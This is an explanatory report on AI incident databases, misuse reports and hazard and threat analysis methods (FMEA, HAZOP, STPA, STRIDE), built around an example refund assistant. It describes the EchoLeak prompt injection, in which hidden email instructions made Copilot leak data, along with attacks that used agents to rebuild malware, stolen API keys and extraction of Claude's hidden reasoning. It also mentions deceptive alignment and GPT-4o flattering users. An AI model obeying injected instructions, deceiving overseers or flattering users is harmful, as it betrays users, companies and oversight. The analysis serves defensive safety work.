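| --- | --- | --- |
| In the database | 1,256 | |
| At work | 286 | |
| Matched to a surveyed task | 214 | 482 |
| Mismatch counted as a cause | 179 | 378 |
| Mismatch attributed to developers | | 293 in the flowchart; about 278 from the percentage in the text |

The 83% is 179 of the 214 workplace incidents that matched a surveyed task. The other 72 workplace incidents matched none and were excluded (the paper gives 66, but 286 minus 214 is 72). The share of all 286 workplace incidents would be between 63%, if none of those 72 involved a mismatch, and 88%, if all of them did.

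The figure for developers is a share of task occurrences, so an incident with five tasks can count five times. The paper's flowchart puts it at 77.5% (293 out of 378) and the text at 73.6%, both roughly three-quarters. The share varies a lot by sector. In customer service, where the refund assistant is used, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute only 44% to developers.

They also told the language model to leave out incidents in which people used AI for illegal, adversarial or malicious purposes, so the 83% is not evidence that bad design causes more harm than attacks do.

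### How far this establishes a cause

Some of the traits come close to restating that the AI made a mistake. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the mismatched task occurrences, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. The prompt defines a basic system as fast and simple "even if less perfect". The refund to the wrong Maria Santos fits this mismatch, because the assistant was imprecise where the company wanted precision, and a more precise assistant would have paid the right customer. But this doesn't explain why the assistant looked up accounts by name.

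The study also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how common mismatches are when nothing goes wrong. If most AI systems at work are more basic than workers would like, most systems involved in incidents will be too, even if the mismatch makes no difference. Applying the same labels to a few hundred uneventful uses of AI would help a lot in finding out whether mismatches cause incidents.

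The evidence about developers is weaker still, because the developers who answered the survey didn't build the systems in the incidents. In one case, a South African legal team's AI tool, Legal Genius, invented case law that ended up in an urgent court filing. Under the study's labels, the tool would count as too imaginative. A survey can show that American developers like imagination in a legal assistant more than lawyers do, but not what the makers of Legal Genius wanted. I doubt anyone wanted invented cases.

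The language model's labels add more uncertainty, because the model worked from news stories, which rarely contain much technical detail. Two researchers checked its answers on 100 incidents and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). However, they were reviewing answers the model had already given, and they relied on the same kind of news coverage. Their agreement shows that the model labelled the stories much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the stories contained the cause. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that their method can't establish causation as a controlled experiment could.

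A few individual cases provide better evidence. Amazon's software for managing its Flex delivery drivers decided whom to dismiss, mainly on punctuality, and penalised drivers for traffic and bad weather. An engineer said that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits far outweighed "the collateral damage". This testimony describes what the company behind the system valued, which a survey of developers unconnected to the system can't do.

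### The same event under two headings

Even the Amazon case doesn't clearly belong to design, because Amazon both built the software and ran it, and letting a program dismiss people with little human review is partly a decision about use. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) classifies automated layoffs without human oversight as irresponsible use, while De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues treat Amazon's automated dismissals as a developers' mismatch. The two teams used the same database but reached opposite conclusions about where the harm in similar events begins.

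Gao and colleagues study downstream developers, who, like the engineers at the refund company, build products on models that others have trained. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86, and then labelled 874 incidents by hand according to the concerns raised in the interviews.

| Concern | Share of incidents | Average importance in the survey, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable model | 50.3% | 4.27 |
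| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 32.4% | 4.24 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 30.9% | 4.21 |
| Malicious use | 27.7% | 4.35 |
| Data leaks from the model | 2.1% | 4.55 |

These shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can have several labels. Unreliable models have the largest share, but irresponsible and malicious use are both common, so the table gives little support to the idea that harm has a single main origin.

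Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. The interviews give this some support, since 13 of the 16 developers raised harmful output and only six raised irresponsible use. The survey supports it much less. Irresponsible use ranked last, but 81% of respondents still rated it very or extremely important, and the gap between scores of 4.21 and 4.55 is small.

By contrast, developers worry a great deal about data leaks, which make up only 2.1% of the database. Gao and colleagues note that the database mostly records what users can see, and users can see a chatbot's insult much more easily than a leak. The low share is therefore poor evidence that leaks are rare or that developers worry too much about them.

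### Deliberate misuse, seen from outside and inside

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind and two other Google organisations, is an early count of deliberate misuse. It covers 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. It separates cases where people exploited what a system could do, such as robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice, from cases where people attacked the system itself.

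Most of the 191 cases that Marchal and colleagues collected needed little technical skill. People faked voices, faces and evidence with tools that anyone could use. The attacks on AI systems were mostly demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues excluded accidents, so we can't use their cases to estimate what share of all harm is deliberate. They also warn that media reports probably miss covert operations.

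AI providers can see some misuse that journalists miss. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That is more than four times the number of cases in the Google study, though it covers one company and one kind of misuse. The figure includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so better detection would raise it even if misuse did not increase.

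Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical. They are therefore evidence that these kinds of misuse can happen, but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

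These cases do show how much has changed since the Google study. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Some of the attackers still have little skill. In 2023 that limited most people to simple fakes, but by 2026 individuals were running multi-victim campaigns that until recently would have required a skilled team.

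Another case shows why outside observers miss so much. The operators of a network of dating apps filled them with AI personas, about three for every real person, and Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators' instructions looked like ordinary role-play. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it. A victim would have seen only a disappointing date, so someone had to look at many accounts together to see the fraud.

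### Attacks on the provider's own service

Two of the attacks in the same report targeted access to the provider's service and its protections. In the first, criminals stole the keys that software companies used to pay for AI services. Each key is a secret string of characters that identifies a customer, and anyone who holds it can use the service on that customer's account. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the refund company's key were stolen this way, the thieves' crimes would appear under the company's account.

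The second attack got past a safeguard inside the service. Claude works through hard problems in text before it answers. Anthropic gives the customer only a coded reference to this text, because competitors could train their own models on the raw version. Anthropic reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, used the same method.

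In both cases the attackers used the ordinary service, through keys or fraudulent accounts. Breaking into the machines that store a model's weights would be a more serious breach. The public knows about these two attacks because the provider chose to disclose them. Anthropic is also describing its competitors, and outsiders don't have the logs they would need to check its claims.

Incident records can also name the wrong model. Anthropic found that over ten days Moonshot had silently forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Suppose the refund company had built its assistant on Kimi during those days. In its incident report, the company would have blamed Kimi for picking the wrong Maria Santos, when Claude might have made the mistake.

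### Would it still have happened?

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues rightly ask whether an incident would still have happened if something had been different. The question works better when we ask it about each party in turn. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test case. Copilot is an office assistant that can read a user's email and documents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an email with hidden instructions could make it reveal private information to an outsider without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it.

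Suppose an attacker had used it first, against an insurance company. Microsoft would be the provider, the insurer would be the deployer, and the employee who owns the mailbox would be the user.

| What if... | Would the leak still have happened? |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft's software had caught the hidden instructions or blocked the outgoing data? | No |
| The insurer had kept Copilot away from outside email or from confidential files? | No |
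| The employee had been more careful about what she clicked? | Yes |
| The attacker had never sent the email? | No |

The provider, the deployer and the attacker could each have prevented the leak. In a hundred incidents like this one, each of the three would be a cause in 100% of cases and the user in none, for a total of 300%. The total exceeds 100% because an incident can have more than one cause. So even if a mismatch did cause 83% of workplace incidents, other parties could still have helped cause more than 17% of them.

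The test identifies everyone who could have prevented the harm, but it doesn't determine who should have. The insurer could have stopped the leak only by giving up much of what it bought Copilot for, while a fix from Microsoft protects every customer. The test can also miss causes. If two attackers had sent the same email, removing either one would not have prevented the leak, so neither would count as a cause under the test.

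Blame is assigned differently in public. A sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, and a spokesperson for its maker said that customers could have adjusted it. Even if that is true, the maker may also have been able to prevent the errors. Richards and colleagues took this example from the responses that the database's editors began tagging in 2023. Of 163 tagged reports, only five were official, proactive statements from the developer or deployer.

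They also found that an obvious culprit doesn't lead to more accountability. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, were 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Victims, parents and lawmakers gave those responses. Counting who gets blamed or who responds is therefore a poor way to measure what causes incidents.

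### What a useful report would contain

The public accounts of EchoLeak describe what happened but not exactly how and why Copilot complied. Such gaps can be justified when very few people know about a weakness, because publishing the details before there is a fix would mostly help attackers, but if attackers already know about it, defenders may as well publicise it. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, a blog post that gives its authors' own views, lists what security teams need to know and ordinary accident reports leave out: how easily an attacker can exploit the weakness, how many people already know about it, how common the product is, and which other products share its components.

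After the $200 email, for example, the company would want to know whether the wording was circulating online, a question that doesn't apply to the mix-up between the two Marias. But shared components matter for accidents too, because every company that uses the same faulty account lookup will have the same problem. The OECD post also warns against the opposite mistake of demanding detailed attack documentation for incidents that involve no attacker. It recommends extra fields for security incidents, or a parallel process, with a clear way to move a report from one to the other. The company will need a way to move reports because it may not know at first whether a strange email was an attack or a forwarded newsletter.

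Ezell and colleagues list what investigators should be able to get when an AI agent causes harm. The first item is the activity log, which covers the instructions, the user's messages, whatever the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. They also ask for system documentation, including the exact version and a record of recent changes. In serious cases, they want investigators to have access to the model itself so that they can try to reproduce the failure. They also ask for details of each tool, such as what it allowed the agent to do and what errors it returned.

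With these records, an investigator could tell apart several ways the Maria Santos mistake could have happened. The assistant may have overlooked the second of two accounts that the lookup tool found. It may have registered both but treated them as belonging to one person. It may have noted in its reasoning that the choice of account was uncertain and paid anyway, or picked the right account and entered the wrong number. Ezell and colleagues call these errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. They trace such errors to the system's design and to its circumstances, such as a tool with too much access or an email with hidden instructions.

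Good records don't always show what caused a harm. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its output, and even a provider with full access can struggle to find the cause. OpenAI had this difficulty in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

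Logs also contain private information, so companies have good reason to delete them. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers can arrange for providers to keep nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that a company can extend to investigate an incident, and longer storage where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when agents handle money. With a 30-day limit, the record of what the assistant did may already be gone if Maria Santos first notices the missing refund six weeks later.

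## Finding hazards: FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

Incident records help only after something has gone wrong and somebody has written about it. Before the assistant answers its first email, the refund company can also do a hazard analysis, which is a structured search for the ways a system can cause harm. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that industry uses over 100 safety analysis techniques, but analysts regularly apply only a few.

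FMEA, HAZOP and STPA are three hazard analysis methods that researchers have tried on AI. In FMEA, analysts go through the parts or steps of a system and ask how each can fail. In HAZOP, they apply a list of prompt words to each step. In STPA, they look for unsafe commands and missing feedback between people, software and machines.

### FMEA, step by step

FMEA stands for failure mode and effects analysis. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers have used it on the space shuttle and US nuclear power plants. Analysts can apply it to a whole machine, one component or a process. The refund assistant carries out a process, so its analysts would begin by listing the steps: read the email, find the customer's account, check the order, decide the amount, order the payment and write back.

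They then ask how each step could go wrong. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) defines a failure mode as any way a part of a system, or a step in a process, might not do its job. The analysts therefore have to agree on what each step is for. The "find the account" step is meant to identify the customer who wrote the email. It fails if it returns no account, somebody else's account, or two accounts when the next step can only handle one.

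For every failure mode, the analysts write down the effect, the cause and the control, which is whatever might catch the failure. They then give three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (*S*) is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence (*O*) is how likely the failure is. Detection (*D*) runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: 1 means that the existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that they almost certainly won't. The product is the risk priority number:

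RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

It ranges from 1 to 1,000, and a higher number means the team should deal with the failure sooner. Here are three rows from an analysis of the assistant, with invented scores.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write back | The reply includes another customer's address and orders | A stranger learns where she lives and what she buys | An earlier lookup is still in the model's input | A clerk reads a sample of replies | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
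| Find the account | The assistant picks another customer with the same name | $40 goes to the wrong person | The lookup uses the name alone | The customer complains and a clerk reverses the payment | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Order the payment | The assistant sends the same order twice | The company pays $40 too much | The payment system answers slowly, so the assistant tries again | A nightly check compares payments with orders | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

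### Two failures that both score 120

The leaked address and the misdirected refund have the same risk priority number (RPN), although they call for very different responses. A clerk can reverse the $40 refund, but nobody can undo the leak once a stranger has read the address. A company that works down the list in order of RPN has no reason to start with the leak.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying the scores is a mistake. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. It might be a hundred times as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as real quantities, so a failure with half the severity score and double the occurrence score gets the same result.

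They also draw on an earlier engineering critique to show how odd the resulting scale is. The three scores can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products. A product of 120 can come from 24 combinations, among the most for any product. The largest product is 1,000 and the next largest is 900.

Small changes in a score can also reorder the list. Suppose the team decides it was too lenient and raises both severities by one point. The leak rises to 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 and the misdirected refund to 5 × 6 × 5 = 150, so the milder failure moves into first place.

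*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, gives an example of this from practice. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400. Overriding a failed check of the radiation dose scored 9 × 4 × 10 = 360, despite having almost twice the severity score. A simple precaution is to look at every failure with a high severity score first, whatever its RPN.

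### Whether separate teams find the same failures

The best evidence on this comes from hospitals. In 2009, two teams in one English hospital trust separately analysed how their hospitals used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They broke the process down in much the same way. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and their scores differed so much that they would have tackled different problems first. Together they found 83 failures, and each missed 33 that the other found.

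Shebl and colleagues compared the two teams' work with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had thought of. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed.

The teams' scores also had no significant correlation with the incident reports, which may be partly because many incidents go unreported. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that a systematic review of records found, so 22 reports are a weak test of the teams' predictions. Underreporting does not explain the missing doses as easily.

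Individuals also disagree about scores. At the radiotherapy centre, staff first scored 34 failure modes individually. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The staff then met, agreed on final scores, dropped two failure modes and added four. The finished table would not show how much their first scores had differed.

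Many organisations struggle to run one team, let alone two whose lists they could merge. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They abandoned seven of the others for lack of time.

### Khlaaf's objection, and a reply

Khlaaf thinks FMEA is the wrong tool for AI because it comes from hardware safety, where engineers can measure how often each part fails, for example as the mean time between failures. Software fails systematically, and Khlaaf argues that measuring its safety through random failures is technically infeasible and doesn't help find the design flaw. The objection applies more strongly to large models, whose behaviour varies and is hard to predict. Khlaaf also suspects that the phrase "software FMEA" has misled people, since it typically refers to work on programmable controllers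 and chips, at a much lower level than most software.

One reply is that analysts can use FMEA without any failure rates. The analysts found the design flaw "The lookup uses the name alone" by asking why a step might fail, before they had scored anything. Shebl and colleagues criticise the scores, but still think it helps a team to list potential failures together, and see no need to turn them into numbers. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which applies non-probabilistic risk management to systems that use language models, includes FMEA among its strategies.

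*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample FMEA entry. The component is the training that steers a model towards the behaviour its developers want. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The cause is that training rewards answers that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful actions that nobody asked for. Engineers can use the entry to decide what to investigate, such as how reviewers judge answers, even though nobody knows the failure rate.

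The same paper extends the example to a variant of FMEA that ranks failures by how critical they are. It rates severity as "catastrophic" and occurrence as "low but non-zero", and concludes that the extreme score justifies significant investment. But with no measured rate of occurrence, the score depends entirely on severity, so any imaginable catastrophe would get much the same score.

So the reply justifies keeping the list of failures but not the risk priority number. The refund company could measure occurrence to some extent by running 1,000 old emails through the assistant and counting the wrong accounts. If it found 30, that rate would apply only to one model, one way of looking up accounts and one set of customers. If the company then started selling in a country where more people share surnames, the old rate would be of very little use.

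Khlaaf's second objection is that analysts who examine a system part by part can miss problems that emerge only when the parts work together. The reply doesn't address this objection.

### HAZOP's guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. For each step of a process, a team states what should happen and applies a fixed list of guide words to that statement. The usual words include "no", "more", "less", "part of", "as well as", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". If the statement is "the assistant refunds the price to the buyer", "no" could mean that the buyer gets nothing, and "more" that she gets $400 instead of $40. "Part of" could mean that she gets a refund for only one of two broken cups, "reverse" that the assistant charges her card again, and "other than" that the refund goes to the other Maria Santos. The words are crude,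 but they make people consider obvious failures. A hospital team that had applied "no" to "the nurse gives the antibiotic" would have thought of omitted doses.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts the guide words to decisions about AI in an exercise that uses "No", "Partial", "Wrong Level", "Deferred", "Assumed" and "As-If". Participants have 90 minutes, without automated help, to find unrecorded reasons to doubt a safety argument. At the refund company, "Assumed" might lead somebody to ask whether clerks read the emails they approve or everyone just assumes they do.

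Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered HAZOP for their study of AI agents but decided against it because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent. A payment fits that assumption. The meaning of a guide word such as "more" or "reverse" is much less clear when the step is "write the customer a helpful reply".

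### STPA on the same assistant

The engineer Nancy Leveson has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004. It assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed", as its handbook puts it (quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). Analysts treat safety as a matter of control, so they ask who or what gives the commands and what feedback comes back.

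Analysts first name the losses people want to avoid. For the refund assistant, these could include the customer or the company losing money, or private details reaching a stranger. The analysts then name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Examples are the company paying money it does not owe or failing to pay money it does. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the company must not pay the same claim twice".

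The second step is to draw the control structure. Analysts usually make a diagram, but a table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Command | What receives it | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Update the model | The assistant | Test results and complaints from companies |
| Manager | Change the refund rules, or pause all refunds | The assistant and the clerks | Weekly totals |
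| Clerk | Approve, issue or reverse a refund | The payment system | The assistant's summaries and customers' phone calls |
| Assistant | Order a refund | The payment system | The customer's account record |

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: a needed command doesn't come, a command causes a hazard, a command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or a command lasts for the wrong length of time.

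| | The assistant orders a refund | The manager pauses all refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | A customer returns a faulty kettle and gets nothing | Refunds continue while a fault sends money to the wrong accounts |
| Given | The money goes to the wrong Maria Santos | The manager reacts to a false alarm, and customers go unpaid |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant pays a claim before the record shows that a clerk has already paid it | The pause begins a day after the fault did |
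| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because the order takes an instant | The manager lifts the pause before engineers have fixed the fault |

A good entry has the five parts that Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set out in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*: the source of the command, the type of error, the command itself, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters most here because ordering a refund is the assistant's job and is unsafe only in certain circumstances, for example when a clerk has already paid it.

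The last step is to work out causal scenarios, the ways the unsafe command could come about. Suppose a customer emails about a broken lamp, gets no answer and phones. A clerk refunds $40 immediately, but the payment system adds clerks' refunds to the account records only at midnight, as its designers intended. When the assistant reaches the email that afternoon, it finds an unpaid claim in the record and orders a second $40 refund.

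The company paid twice even though nothing had broken. The clerk followed the rules, the payment system kept to its schedule, and the assistant read the record correctly, but the assistant did not receive information about the phone call in time. Engineers could make the system update the record immediately, or have the assistant check a list of the day's phone refunds before it pays.

The FMEA table also includes a double payment, but that one happens because the payment system answers slowly and the assistant tries again. The company could fix that fault completely and still pay for the lamp twice. A thorough FMEA team might have thought of the phone call, since "the record is out of date" is a possible failure of the step "check the order". But the record was working as its designers intended, so the team would have had to question the design of a part that hadn't failed. In STPA, the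 analysts reach that question as soon as they ask what feedback the assistant has.

### An early test on a text-to-image product

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried FMEA and STPA on a product that makes pictures from written descriptions. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had built or evaluated such models. They then applied each method once to each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for text and pictures, and use by a filmmaker planning a video for a client. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses.

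| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Rismani and colleagues call their lists non-exhaustive, and a failure mode is a different kind of thing from an unsafe command, so the contents of the lists are more interesting than their lengths.

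With both methods, Rismani and colleagues noticed that a filter for removing non-English text could also remove new English words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might not be able to draw what artists from those groups described. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

Only STPA found problems between teams. One team decides what the filters should remove, and another builds the product. If the first team sends its requirements too late, the second can't include the right filters, however well each filter works. The analysis also found that the combined product lacks a feedback loop, so the people who tune the image model never see what the output filter blocks.

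This seems to be an advantage of STPA, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. For the data stage, the FMEA began from six published filtering steps, which did not include agreeing on the requirements. Analysts could add that step and then use FMEA to ask what happens if it goes wrong. They are less likely to leave it out in STPA because they have to show who gives each command.

The test was also small, and Rismani and colleagues did all the analysis themselves. Four of them had used the methods before, in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The same person led all six analyses using the same interviews, and would almost certainly have remembered earlier results when starting later analyses. Rismani and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and add that predictions of failures that haven't happened are hard to validate.

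In an earlier experiment, which did not involve AI, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner kept the people doing the analysis separate from the people judging it. They split 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each system. The methods were FMEA, STPA and fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an unwanted event. The students didn't know what the researchers hoped to find.

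| Method | Average share of safety requirements | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA's 44% is its share of the requirements counted across all three methods, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's count by the combined total. Nobody knows how many requirements all three missed. The students using STPA wrote down about a third more requirements than those using FMEA but took about a quarter longer, so the two methods produced similar numbers of requirements per hour. Each group pooled its answers, so the figures come from nine reports rather than 63 separate attempts.

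A better test would follow a system through its life and compare the causes analysts predicted with what went wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests this, and notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead. The hospital study of omitted doses is a rare example of the better test. FMEA did badly in it, though STPA might have done badly too.

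### Language models since 2025

The more recent *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a system much more like the refund assistant, in which language models call other programs, as the assistant does when it orders a payment. One command it examines is data scientists modifying those models. Its checklist divides the four kinds of unsafe command into six: absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged, or stopped early.

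The same checklist applies to the refund company. If the company shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the assistant, the command is absent. If engineers update the assistant a week before the new policy starts, the command is mistimed, and customers lose refunds that the company still owes them. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, finds that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Carlucci and colleagues use public documents to apply STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company. One of their general conclusions is that a correct command can be useless if monitoring is slow. The refund company has the same problem on a small scale, because pausing refunds does little good if the manager learns of a fault from weekly totals. They offer their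 work as a demonstration of the methods, and it isn't evidence about how any particular company operates.

Analysts choose which losses count, and the choice can change the whole analysis. If a company listed only its own financial losses, it would find nothing wrong with an assistant that refused valid refunds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the same steps with losses as severe as economic collapse and human extinction.

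The results of STPA also depend on who carries it out. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, and say the purpose is to make the analysts' judgements open to checking. That is reasonable, but it means a company shouldn't treat one team's STPA as complete any more than one team's FMEA.

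Language models can do some of this work. In an early attempt, Qi and Zhao (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse automatic car brakes and an electricity management system. They judged it unreliable without human experts, but thought that experts who went back and forth with it might do better than experts alone. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study is a poor guide to what they can do now. Interest in using them has also grown. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four language models to propose failure modes for a radiotherapy planning system, because FMEA is slow and depends heavily on experts' experience.

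*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes rules for a language model that carries out STPA. The model should disclose the settings that affect how much its answers vary, and should not present the result of a single run as stable. When reproducibility matters, it should recommend repeated runs or a vote among several models.

Repeated runs are a good idea, but voting on the results could discard hazards. The two hospital teams found 83 failures between them, and 66 of those were on only one list, so keeping only the failures that both teams listed would have discarded those 66. It seems better to keep everything that any run finds and have an engineer remove the entries that make no sense. Even then, ten runs of one model may all miss the same hazard.

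### The operational design domain

Analysts can't start any of these methods until they know what the system is for and where it will operate. Khlaaf suggests writing this down as an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that engineers have shown to be safe on a motorway in clear weather may still be unsafe in a city or in snow.

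The refund assistant's domain might be emails in English about orders from the past year, with refunds of up to $50, a clerk on duty and the model version that the company tested. The company has to decide what the assistant should do at the edge of each condition. For example, if an email is half in Portuguese or an order is 13 months old, the assistant could refuse, carry on or hand the case to a clerk.

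Khlaaf's version for AI has five main categories: the application, the people involved, the way harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Analysts go through the combinations and look for hazards in each. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. If some skin tones are poorly represented in its training data, the program is more likely to miss cancer in patients with those skin tones. An average accuracy figure might hide this, but an analyst who has to consider race as well as the medical use has a good chance of spotting it.

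A system can still operate outside its domain after the domain has been written down. Ordinary code can check the date of an order or the size of a refund, but it is much harder to write code that recognises a grieving customer or a complaint that is really a legal threat. The company may end up relying on a language model to decide whether an email is too unusual for a language model to handle, and the analysts should then treat that decision as another step that can fail.

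The domain also helps to explain Khlaaf's view that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every use at once. An FMEA team needs a list of steps, and a general-purpose model has no single list. An STPA team needs to define the losses and the control structure, which depend on who connects the model and what they connect it to.

The number of combinations alone would make the analysis impractical. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 fields of application, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 2,261 combinations without counting different users or routes of harm. If each took ten hours, the low end of what Rismani and colleagues' analyses needed, one person would need about 11 years of full-time work. An analyst could skip the many combinations that would be pointless, but the lists also leave out uses that nobody has invented yet.

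A provider can still do part of the analysis once for everyone. It can measure and publish how often its model mixes up people with the same name or follows instructions hidden in an email. The refund company can then use those figures in its own analysis, along with the cost of a mix-up and the chance that a clerk catches it.

The figures hold only for the model that the provider tested. As soon as the provider updates the hosted model, the assistant is outside its operational design domain, even though the refund company has changed nothing. The company needs to know about the update and then review every part of the analysis that relied on the old model's behaviour.

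## Finding threats: data-flow diagrams, STRIDE and attack catalogues

Threat modelling is a structured search for the ways someone could attack a system. It starts with the attacker, whereas an engineer could finish all three hazard analyses of the refund assistant without considering anyone who wants to steal from the company. Engineers can begin as soon as they have a rough plan of the system. They list what is worth protecting, draw how information moves, mark where trusted and untrusted parts meet, and ask what an attacker could do at each point.

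### Drawing the refund assistant

An attacker might want the company's money, its customers' addresses and order histories, or the secret key that gives the company access to the hosted model. The company also needs to protect the service, because honest customers suffer if someone makes the mailbox unusable, and the activity log, because without it nobody can work out who caused a refund.

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, which has only four kinds of element.

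| Kind of element | In the refund assistant |
| --- | --- |
| External entity (a person or outside system) | Customers, clerks, the parcel-tracking site |
| Process (a program that does something) | The wrapper that runs the tools, the language model, the payment system |
| Data store (a place where information stays) | The mailbox, the account records, the activity log |
| Data flow (information on the move) | An email to the mailbox, and from there to the wrapper; an account record and a delivery date to the wrapper; a request to the model, and its reply; a clerk's approval and the wrapper's refund order to the payment system; an answer to the customer; an entry in the log |

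The engineers then add trust boundaries where information passes between parts that the company trusts to different degrees. A customer's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the mailbox, as does a delivery date when it arrives from the tracking site.

The rest of the diagram is harder to draw, because the wrapper combines the company's instructions, the email and the delivery date into a single text, and nobody can draw a line inside the model that reliably keeps them apart. It makes sense to draw another boundary at the model's output, and to trust that output no more than the least trustworthy text in the input. If the payment system makes every payment specified in the output, the company has more or less let strangers give the payment system instructions.

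### Six questions about each part

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Analysts check each element of a data-flow diagram only for the kinds that apply to it, which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) list in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*.

| Kind of threat | A question about the refund assistant | Elements it applies to |
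| --- | --- | --- |
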